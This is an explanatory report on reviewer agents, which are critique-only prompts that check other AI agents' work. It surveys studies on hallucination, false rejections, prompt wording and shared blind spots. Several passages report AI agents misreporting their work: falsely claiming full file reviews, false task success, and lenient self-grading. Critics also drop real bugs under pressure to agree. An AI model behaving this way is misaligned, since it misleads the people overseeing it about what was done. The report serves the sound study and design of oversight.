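# Reviewer agents: using critique-only prompts to filter the output of other AI agents

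## What a reviewer agent is and where it stands

A reviewer agent is a language model that looks for faults in another AI agent's work but does not do the work itself. Developers add reviewers because agents make mistakes that look like finished work and judge their own output badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observed that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre.

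A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on the model's role and limits. The same model can draft a contract under one system prompt and look for faults in it under another, so a reviewer needs only different instructions, not special software. A critique-only prompt is a system prompt with instructions to find and report faults but never to write or edit the work.

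A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it use tools, such as a web search or a command line, see the results and choose its next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In the system it describes, a lead agent plans the research and creates child agents that search in parallel. The lead agent is an orchestrator, meaning that it hands out tasks and decides what to do with the results. An orchestrator can also be ordinary program code, since a few lines can call the child agent, call the reviewer and act on the reviewer's answer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which code fixes the order of the steps, and counts the pairing of a writer with a reviewer as a workflow.

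Different papers call the reviewer a critic, verifier, evaluator or supervisor, and the child agent a generator, executor, solver or primary agent.

### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination, in the broad sense, is content that a model states as fact even though it is invented, unsupported by the given sources, or wrong about what the agent did.

*Why language models hallucinate* describes how OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The chatbot confidently invented three different titles, all wrong. To catch an error like this, a reviewer has to know the truth or look it up.

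A model can also make claims that are contradicted or unsupported by a document it was given. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and the model's summary gives 60. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls this contradiction an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary says the contract renews every year but the contract doesn't mention renewal, the hallucination is extrinsic, meaning the statement can't be confirmed from the source, though it may be true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mainly distinguishes factuality, which concerns the world, from faithfulness, which concerns the model's input and instructions.

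Agents act as well as write, so they can also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final response or did not mention the gap.

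Coding agents also make false reports in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because every database command began with a comment and the agent's code discarded commands that did.

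Researchers disagree about whether a false work report is a hallucination. Smyth and colleagues separate the two because researchers judge hallucinations against the input or the world, whereas the agent's own record of tool use already contains the evidence against a false work report. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) extends the term to "fictitious or erroneous operations". The broad usage is convenient for discussing reviewers, but the narrower one helps explain why a reviewer that sees only the closing message has little chance of catching a false work report, however good its instructions.

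Even the full record of an agent's actions may not be enough for a reviewer to tell whether the task was done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicts it. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among the agent designs that explicitly announce completion. Language models acting as judges tended to take long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, but it was the contents of the database that showed whether the agent had succeeded.

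### From task to verdict

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, built a nearly minimal version of this arrangement for olympiad mathematics problems. The child agent receives a problem and writes a solution. The reviewer receives the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and returns a verdict of ACCEPT or REJECT with a written critique. On ACCEPT, the program delivers the solution. On REJECT, it sends the solution and the critique back to the child agent, which revises once, and the program delivers the revision without any further check.

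Even this small system needs a rule for when a reviewer returns nothing usable. Tanveer's program treats an empty or garbled review as acceptance. In an early run, a provider's usage limit cut off one reviewer's answers on 29% of the problems, and the program accepted all of those solutions. Tanveer noticed, shortened the reviewer's input and ran all the reviews again. In a commercial product, the same fault could go unnoticed for a long time because the program records an acceptance whether the reviewer approves a solution or fails to review it.

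Designers also have to decide what the reviewer sees and what it may do. In the coding experiments in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer starts in a fresh conversation with the task description and access to the child agent's workspace. It can run its own tests there but isn't allowed to change the work. Some versions show it only the child agent's changes, while others show it the whole record of steps. The reviewer can be the same model as the child agent or a different one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) notes that developers have begun to build review by a different model into coding assistants.

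### Gates, revise loops and advice

A verdict has no effect until the orchestrator acts on it. In a gate, the orchestrator responds to a rejection by withholding the draft or blocking the action. *VReAct* (2026) describes a strict version, in which a controller enforces the verdict and the agent cannot proceed past a rejection. The paper uses "gate" only for checks in ordinary program logic, such as a compiler, a test runner or a search for a forbidden pattern, and Anthropic also uses the word for programmatic checks. Many other writers let a model serve as the gate. A programmed check gives the same result every time, but it misses any fault its author did not specify. A model can detect such faults, though it can also judge the same draft differently on two occasions.

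A revise loop sends the rejected draft back to the child agent with the critique. In Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), the loop repeats until the draft meets a quality threshold or has gone through a maximum number of rounds. Without these limits, the reviewer can keep finding minor faults and the child agent can keep making changes long after quality has stopped improving. Anthropic advises against the loop when first drafts are already good enough, when the criteria are too subjective for a model to apply consistently, or when a conventional tool can do the checking.

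An advisory reviewer only reports the problems it finds. *Building effective agents* gives the example of several prompts that check the same piece of code and flag security holes. A person or the orchestrator can then weigh the flags or ignore them.

A fault the reviewer misses gets through in all three arrangements, but a mistaken rejection does different harm in each. A gate discards good work. A revise loop runs an unnecessary round, in which the child agent may spoil a correct draft. Bad advice wastes the reader's time, and a reader who gets it often enough stops reading the advice.

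Working systems often mix the arrangements. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a system that simulates materials atom by atom. Before one of its child agents can submit a computing job, two reviewers each vote Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. A single Malicious vote makes the verdict Fail. A Reject vote, or a large enough share of Concerns, sends the job back with a summary of the objections. If the objections persist after the permitted retries, the subtask fails, so the revise loop ends in a gate.

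A developer can also make the child agent check its own work instead of adding a separate reviewer. Zhang and colleagues compared separate reviewers with three ways of doing this, which were giving the agent instructions at the start, reminding it along the way, and stopping it from finishing until it had looked again. They tried 17 designs on seven coding models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the designs with a separate reviewer raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on average and cost 13 to 25% more. A checking instruction in the system prompt raised it by 3.3 points, and the best of the designs that stopped the agent from finishing raised it by 6.0.

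The result on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from software projects, is less one-sided. The reviewer designs gained between 3.9 and 6.6 points, but one refusal design, which rejects the agent's attempt to finish, gained 6.2 without a reviewer. The reviewer's advantage on this benchmark is mostly its lower cost. It added at most 4% to the cost of a run, while refusal designs added about 50%.

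### Recall, precision and false rejections

Recall is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects. Precision is the share of its rejections that point to a real fault.

Suppose a child agent writes 100 drafts, 20 of which are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 15 of the wrong drafts and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The reviewer's recall is 75% and its false-rejection rate is 10%. Its precision is about 65%, because 15 of its 23 rejections are justified.

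None of these figures means much alone. A reviewer that rejects everything has perfect recall, so Tanveer reads recall alongside the number of rejections. Precision depends on the child agent as much as on the reviewer. If the same reviewer checks a better child agent, with only 4 wrong drafts in 100, it will reject 3 bad drafts and about 10 good ones, so most of its complaints will be groundless.

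### Origins, 2023 to 2024

The first widely cited experiments had no separate reviewer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Feedback helped more when it was specific. For example, on a task of reversing a text's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

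Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9% to 93.1% of problems solved. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain grew to more than five percentage points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues examined that weakness in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023, published in final form in 2024) by asking models to review and correct their own reasoning with no outside help. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it more often turned a right answer wrong (later called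 damage) than a wrong answer right (repair).

Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier papers had reported gains. Some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one but is impossible in real use. Another paper had compared a debate among copies of a model with a majority vote over fewer answers than the debate used. When Huang and colleagues used nine answers for each method, the debate reached 83.0% and a simple majority vote over independent answers reached 88.2%. On one writing task, *Self-Refine* had left requirements out of the prompt for the first draft but included them in the feedback prompt. When the first prompt included those requirements, a single draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

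A good part of *Self-Refine* still holds. Huang and colleagues mainly tested reasoning, where an answer is right or wrong, while most of the large gains in *Self-Refine* came from tasks in which people or another model picked the version they preferred. A model could make a reply more engaging even if it couldn't tell whether its own arithmetic was correct.

Meanwhile, other researchers were making review a separate role. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which presents a framework for building systems out of conversing agents, describes a program that answers questions about supply chains. An agent named Commander passes each question to a Writer, which produces code, and then shows the code to a Safeguard. If the Safeguard raises an alarm, the Commander returns the code to the Writer; otherwise it runs the code. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, this arrangement detected unsafe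 code better than a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. The improvement was 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5, as measured by F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a system modelled on a software company with five roles, including a quality-assurance engineer that writes tests. The system's first version relied on models reading the code and missed errors, which the researchers attributed to hallucination in the review itself. They then had the engineer agent run its code and debug it against the test results, with at most three retries, which raised the score on a standard set of Python tasks by 5.4 points.

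All these results come from models that are now several generations old. Later sections report what researchers and companies have found since, starting with the instructions that turn a model into a critic.

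## What a critique-only prompt says and what it changes

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) prints the whole system prompt of a reviewer agent called the Critical Reviewer. In the paper's system, a small language model, the orchestrator, breaks a problem such as a competition mathematics question into subtasks and hands them to agents that reason, write code or search Wikipedia. The orchestrator calls the Critical Reviewer when their work needs checking.

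### The clauses of the Critical Reviewer prompt

The prompt first tells the reviewer to "actively refute and challenge" the reasoning and to take a skeptical, adversarial stance. Models that judge other models' work tend to approve it, and this instruction pushes against that tendency. The prompt then tells the reviewer to look for logical flaws, unverified assumptions, calculation errors, faulty tool calls and factual inaccuracies. Listing these targets matters because an experiment described below found that a model asked only whether a text contains an error can miss whole classes of error.

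The prompt also limits the reviewer to identifying, challenging and reporting errors, and expressly forbids it from generating new solutions. Without this ban, a model given a problem and an attempted solution could easily solve the problem again and report its own answer. The orchestrator would then have two competing answers, with no account of what went wrong in the first and no review of the second.

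The reviewer must also assume by default that its input may contain flaws. It must not conform to earlier conclusions or presume that they are right. These instructions suit the system because the reviewer reads the full conversation history, in which several agents may already have agreed on an answer. It is also told to pick out factual claims that nothing in the context supports, a description close to the definition of an extrinsic hallucination.

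The output format is a list of specific errors, with the location and cause of each. With these details, the child agent can act on each complaint, and the orchestrator can check whether it is true.

The prompt doesn't specify what the reviewer should write if it finds no problems, and it doesn't ask for an accept-or-reject verdict, so the orchestrator has to read the list and decide how serious the criticisms are. The critique-only role also conflicts with a line in the prompt that tells the reviewer to focus on solving the problem in the query. The same line appears in the prompts of the agents that do solve problems. The paper's description of the reviewer conflicts with the role too, because it has the reviewer suggesting fixes.

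In the paper's worked example, one agent's code counted 21 ways to fill a small grid with digits, while another agent's reasoning gave 45. The orchestrator planned to have the Critical Reviewer "identify and correct" the flaw in the code. The reviewer found that the code had excluded leading zeros, which the problem allows, and then stated that the correct answer was 45. This was right, but the reviewer's prompt had told it to leave solutions to other agents, and that ban is weak if the orchestrator keeps asking the reviewer for solutions.

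### Whether the ban on fixes is worth having

Banning the reviewer from proposing fixes has a drawback, because a reviewer that understands a fault can often repair it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), by Jin and Chen, provides some evidence for the ban. They asked models to judge whether a program met its written requirement. When the models also had to justify the verdict and propose a fix, they rejected more correct programs. The false-rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, averaged over five models and three sets of Python problems.

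Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, computed those averages, then repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a smaller effect. These models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they added an explanation and 16.0% when they also added a fix. They wrongly accepted about 1% of buggy programs under each prompt.

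Even those figures overstate the reviewers' errors, because many of the programs labeled correct were defective. In one check, Farrag confirmed defects in 39 programs that had passed an earlier audit, and a reviewer had already identified the defect in 29 of them. With corrected labels, the false-rejection rate was 3.7% when reviewers gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

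Most of the increase in false rejections on the original labels appeared when reviewers were asked to explain their verdicts, before they were also asked for fixes. A critique-only reviewer still has to explain its objections, so banning fixes avoids only the smaller part of that increase. When a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program, the fix it proposed passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Farrag estimates that among 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections and produce about nine working repairs.

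Banning fixes therefore seems to do more harm than good for short functions that have tests. The ban makes more sense when there is no way to test the reviewer's fix. In Farrag's experiment, 17.5% of the fixes that reviewers proposed for programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run. Without tests, those fixes could have been accepted.

Another reason to keep repair away from the reviewer is that doing repairs can make a model more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) examines models that had already carried out a repair of the kind they were about to judge. Their false alarms fell by up to 11.5 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that they had become better at telling sound work from faulty work. A developer who looked only at the flagged items would mistake this leniency for an improvement.

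### Anthropic's evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of a reviewer whose prompt needed a lot of correction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) identifies Rajasekaran as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. Rajasekaran wanted Claude to design good web pages and to build complete applications without human help.

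Agents that graded their own work praised it, so Rajasekaran gave the grading to a second agent, the evaluator. As a language model itself, the evaluator still tended to grade model output generously. But making a separate evaluator skeptical was far easier than making the generator (the child agent) critical of its own work.

The first trials were in page design, where no test can settle whether a layout is good. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and put them in the prompts of both the generator and the evaluator. The evaluator's prompt also included examples with detailed scores, so that it would score pages more as Rajasekaran would. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, clicked through it, scored it and wrote a critique, and the generator tried again. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

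The wording of the criteria also affected the pages directly. The criteria described the best designs as "museum quality", which pushed the pages towards one particular look. Even the first drafts, which no evaluator had seen, were better than pages made without the criteria. Part of the apparent benefit of review therefore came from giving the generator the criteria in advance. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks.

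For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner that expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. The generator worked in sprints, each covering one feature. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done; the agreement for one sprint had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator used the running application as a customer would. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of the faults.

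Early evaluators found real faults, then argued that they were minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed bugs that only unusual inputs would expose. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs for places where its judgement differed from his own, and changed the prompt to correct them. He needed several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable.

The evaluator in this case found the faults but still reached the wrong verdict, so an instruction to look harder would not have helped. A critique-only prompt can take some of the decision away from the model by setting a fixed threshold or a rule that certain faults always mean rejection.

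The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features it had not tested. It also caught faults that other checks had missed. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), describes one that had passed the automated tests, an error in how the server matched web addresses to functions.

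Rajasekaran compared the three-agent system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the game did not respond to the keyboard. The three-agent system took about six hours and cost $200. Its game was playable, but the physics were rough and the player could not get past one wall.

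That is a big difference, at more than 20 times the cost, but each setup was run only once, and the evaluator was not the only thing that changed. The planner had also turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the two generators were building different programs.

During this work, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The generator could now do many tasks well alone that had needed the evaluator's checks with Opus 4.5, so the evaluator was unnecessary for those. It was still worth using on harder parts. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It was little help with the music itself because it could not hear.

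Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. The same is probably true of a reviewer's prompt. If a developer made the prompt harsher to offset one model's lenient reviews, it may be too harsh for that model's successor.

### What different wording changes

Rajasekaran tuned the prompt by eye. Other researchers have planted known errors in texts and counted how many a reviewer finds under different instructions.

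In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) put errors into step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictures. They removed a necessary step from some (omission), made others contradict themselves, and added invented details to others (hallucination). A model then judged the explanations under three prompts. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. The omission-targeted prompt also told the model to check for a missing premise.

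| Prompt | Clean explanations flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Switching from the generic prompt to the taxonomy prompt is among the clearest improvements in this literature, because it raised the share of omissions found by 48 points without adding false alarms. The next change was not worth making. It raised the share of omissions found by another 11 points, but false alarms rose by 30 points and the model did worse on the other two kinds of error, apparently because it now reported omissions too readily.

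Park and colleagues describe the detection of contradictions and hallucinations as largely insensitive to wording. That is fair compared with omissions, since even the generic prompt found at least three-quarters of these errors. But hallucination detection still rose from 82% to 99%, so the share missed fell from 18% to 1%, which a developer would care about. They also note that a reviewer finds an error type best when its operator already suspects that type, even though the errors nobody anticipated are the ones that most need finding.

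Checks for hallucinated citations seem to be more sensitive to wording. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check whether citations are real, four models judged 150 citations under four versions of the same prompt: the standard one, one without the list of error types, one that encouraged the model to answer that it was uncertain, and a terse one. On average, 17.4% of verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt, and a single change of wording could move the false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The results may differ from Park and colleagues' because their judge could check an invented detail against the picture, while a model judging an unfamiliar citation has less evidence to use.

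In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, planting 357 errors in 30 real scientific papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as a conflict between methods and results. Each model reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of structured instructions. Claude Code, in the last row below, is Claude Opus 4.7 working as an agent that can run code and fetch papers.

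| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, structured | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

*Share of planted errors that each reviewer found.*

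The structured prompt helped the weaker reviewers most. Its length explains at most part of the gain. With a concise version, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% on astrophysics, better than with the 978-line version, and 76.1% on machine learning, which was worse.

Claude Code's gain came partly from how it used its tools. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts under the structured prompt and none under the single-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools both times. Even with the structured prompt, it never fetched a cited paper, and it found only 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Another system by the same researchers found 46.7%, and its program retrieves the cited papers itself, which suggests that a check that must happen every time is safer in code than in a prompt.

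The structured prompt had mixed effects on false flags. Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review copies with no planted errors, and measured what share of each system's flags were clearly false. On astrophysics papers, the structured prompt lowered this share from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but raised it from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. On machine learning papers, the share rose for all three models. For Claude Code, it fell on both sets of papers.

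The share of false flags rose partly because the long, structured prompt produced fewer flags in total. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false flags out of 131 with the short prompt and 9 out of 69 with the long one. The long prompt roughly halved the number of general comments, which are rarely wrong, and left a larger proportion of mathematical ones, which often are. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of the general ones. A developer who wants fewer false alarms might do better to require proof for mathematical objections than to soften the whole prompt.

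### How adversarial review goes wrong

In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer agent examines a piece of code, and a critic agent then checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The two exchange messages until they agree or have gone through five rounds. The main agent changes the code only after this exchange ends. All the agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5.

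This approach solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for either a single reviewer or no review. Qiu and Gill then tested the quality of the reviews on 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). Another model compared the agents' comments with human reviewers' comments on the same changes.

The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

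Precision here is the share of the agents' comments that match a human comment, and recall is the share of the human comments that the agents matched. Suppose the human made four comments, the agents made five, and two of them match. Precision is 40%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 0.44. F1 penalizes indiscriminate criticism, so an agent that made 50 comments and matched all four human ones would score only 0.15 despite perfect recall.

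The reviewer and critic scored 0.457. A single reviewer, with no critic, scored 0.495.

Two cases show what went wrong. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative bug. The judge counted three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug.

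The prompts were fairly mild, though both failures look like what one would expect from an aggressive prompt. The reviewer's prompt even included the line "If the diff looks correct, say so" (a diff is the list of changed lines). Qiu and Gill blame the pressure to agree. Two agents that must produce a joint review can reach agreement by accepting each other's guesses or dropping an objection, without rechecking the code.

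Their fix changed only the wording. The critic now had to agree with a finding, disagree and cite specific code, or doubt it without such evidence. When the critic doubted a finding, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The new prompt also included a warning to the reviewer not to drop sound findings just because the two were close to agreeing. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods compared.

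The improvement over a single reviewer is modest, and it might be smaller on other code because Qiu and Gill wrote the new wording after studying failures on the same benchmark. The scoring also penalises valid comments that no human made. Still, changing only the wording changed the score by 0.076, twice the difference between the single reviewer and the best version.

Speculation does more harm when an agent acts on it. In another of Qiu and Gill's experiments, which used the original wording, one task was to add an option to the part of an astronomy library that writes tables. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic did not reject the question as out of scope, so the main agent rewrote working code, and the result failed the tests. An agent without review had solved the task with a smaller change. Across all 500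 tasks in that experiment, review still raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2%, but it used about four and a half times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

### Whether a reviewer may find nothing

The argument for a hostile reviewer is that models are lenient. Anthropic's evaluator supports this, since by default it excused faults that it had found. A reviewer told to assume the work is flawed may at least report the faults it finds.

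A prompt like the Critical Reviewer's requires a list of errors and doesn't allow for an empty one. A model that finds no errors can then follow its instructions only by inventing or exaggerating one. These false complaints matter most when the work is mostly good. The omission-targeted prompt in Park and colleagues' test illustrates the risk, since it led the judge to flag half of the sound explanations.

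A hostile prompt does less harm when a person sorts through the objections than when an automatic gate acts on them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of proving theorems with AI agents, describes a verifier told to attack every claim. The economist treated each objection as something to investigate. Many came from mismatched conventions or demanded needless generality, and a person had to weed them out.

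None of these experiments varied only hostility, so the evidence is indirect. Demanding evidence from the reviewer worked against both reflexive agreement and unfounded suspicion. It seems better to be strict about what the reviewer must check and cite, and to let it answer "no issues found". Developers can also rule out whole classes of complaint, as GitHub does by telling its critic not to comment on style.

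Requiring the reviewer to write "no issues found" when it approves also lets the orchestrator distinguish an approval from a failed review and rerun the review if it failed. Tanveer's program could not make this distinction.

The phrase should not be given too much weight. *Theorist Toolbox* points out that when a verifier fails to break a claim, it has failed only on the attempts it made. Some of the numerical checks in that project used a single random seed, meaning one set of simulated data, so a false claim could have passed them by luck. If a reviewer lists the checks it ran alongside its verdict, the orchestrator can see how limited they were.

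## How much the reviewer shares with the agent it reviews

A reviewer with good instructions can still repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. It may have read the conversation in which the child agent made the mistake, or followed that agent's reasoning too closely. It may also be the same model, with the same training data and tendencies.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, give an example of a reviewer repeating an error from the solution it reviewed. Two models were asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, because these numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then copied the list that stopped at 29 and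 answered 10.

### Starting a new session

The easiest way to reduce what a reviewer shares with the agent it reviews is to withhold the conversation. Song tested whether this helps, and whether using a different model helps more. The test used 30 pieces of work in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each had five planted errors, such as a false fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Song had each piece reviewed in ten ways, three times each, for a total of 900 sessions. A program then matched the findings to the 150 planted errors and calculated F1.

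When Claude reviewed its work in the conversation where it had written it, F1 was 27.1%. In a new session that contained only the finished work, F1 was 28.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. When Claude was asked to review the work again in the same conversation and look harder at parts it had not yet mentioned, F1 was 21.7%, and this was the only condition that differed significantly from the new session.

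The other conditions also used new sessions, some with the user's original request and some without it.

| Reviewer in a new session | Request and work | Work only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |

*F1 against the planted errors.*

Claude did worse in a new session that included the request than in the original conversation. If a new session has any real advantage, it may come from hiding the request rather than the conversation. Song didn't test the effect of hiding the request for significance, and hiding it had no effect for GPT-5.4. A reviewer that doesn't know what the user asked for also can't notice that the child agent did something else.

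The new session's lead also came from a single run. It scored higher than the same conversation in the first run (37.2% against 25.7%) but lower in the second (25.0% against 28.6%). Song discarded the third same-conversation run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so they couldn't be confirmed as unedited model output. The remaining same-model records contain no raw output either, and Song treats them as unverified.

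### Adding a second model

No single reviewer from another company was significantly better than Claude in a new session, but a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together matched significantly more of the 150 planted errors than two Claude reviews from separate new sessions. In the first run, Claude matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common, for a combined total of 85 (56.7%). The two Claude reviews together matched 64 (42.7%).

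The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from the difference between the models. GPT-5.4 alone matched as many errors as two Claude reviews did. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that was not significant. Song acknowledges that the experiment does not separate model difference from reviewer capability.

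The two models' findings were also far from independent. If they had been, the pair would have matched about 64% of the errors (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share matched only to 58.0%.

Whether a different model does better than Claude seems to depend on the type of work. On the tutorials, all six conditions with a different model scored higher than all four with Claude. On code, Claude in a new session scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance.

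A different model also raises false alarms of its own. By a rough keyword count, 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because its training data didn't include it. If a child agent believed such a critique, it would remove something correct.

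The totals are uncertain for two reasons. The scoring program looked for keywords shared with the Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. It could also credit a finding merely for pointing to the right line.

This experiment has a more basic problem as a test of shared blind spots. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors on purpose, in separate sessions. A reviewer using the same model should be most likely to miss mistakes that Claude made without noticing, and the planted errors were not of that kind.

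### Accepting the author's framing

A reviewer in a new session still reads the child agent's solution, which can mislead it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how this happens. One model wrote an answer, the same model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model acted as judge. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

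The paper's critics were much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of about 49% on the grid puzzles and a false-rejection rate of about 3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of about 78%. These rates are converted from the paper's figures, because the paper counts agreement with the answer as the positive result. Its "false positive" is a critic endorsing a wrong answer, which this report counts as a missed error that lowers recall, and its "false negative" is a false rejection.

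In 85 to 100% of the missed errors examined, the critic had accepted the author's framing, which Elasky and colleagues call frame inheritance. The critic adopted the author's rule or way of dividing up the problem and checked whether the answer was consistent with it, so an answer derived correctly from a wrong rule would pass. When critics reached the right verdict, they had worked out the result again in 95 to 100% of cases.

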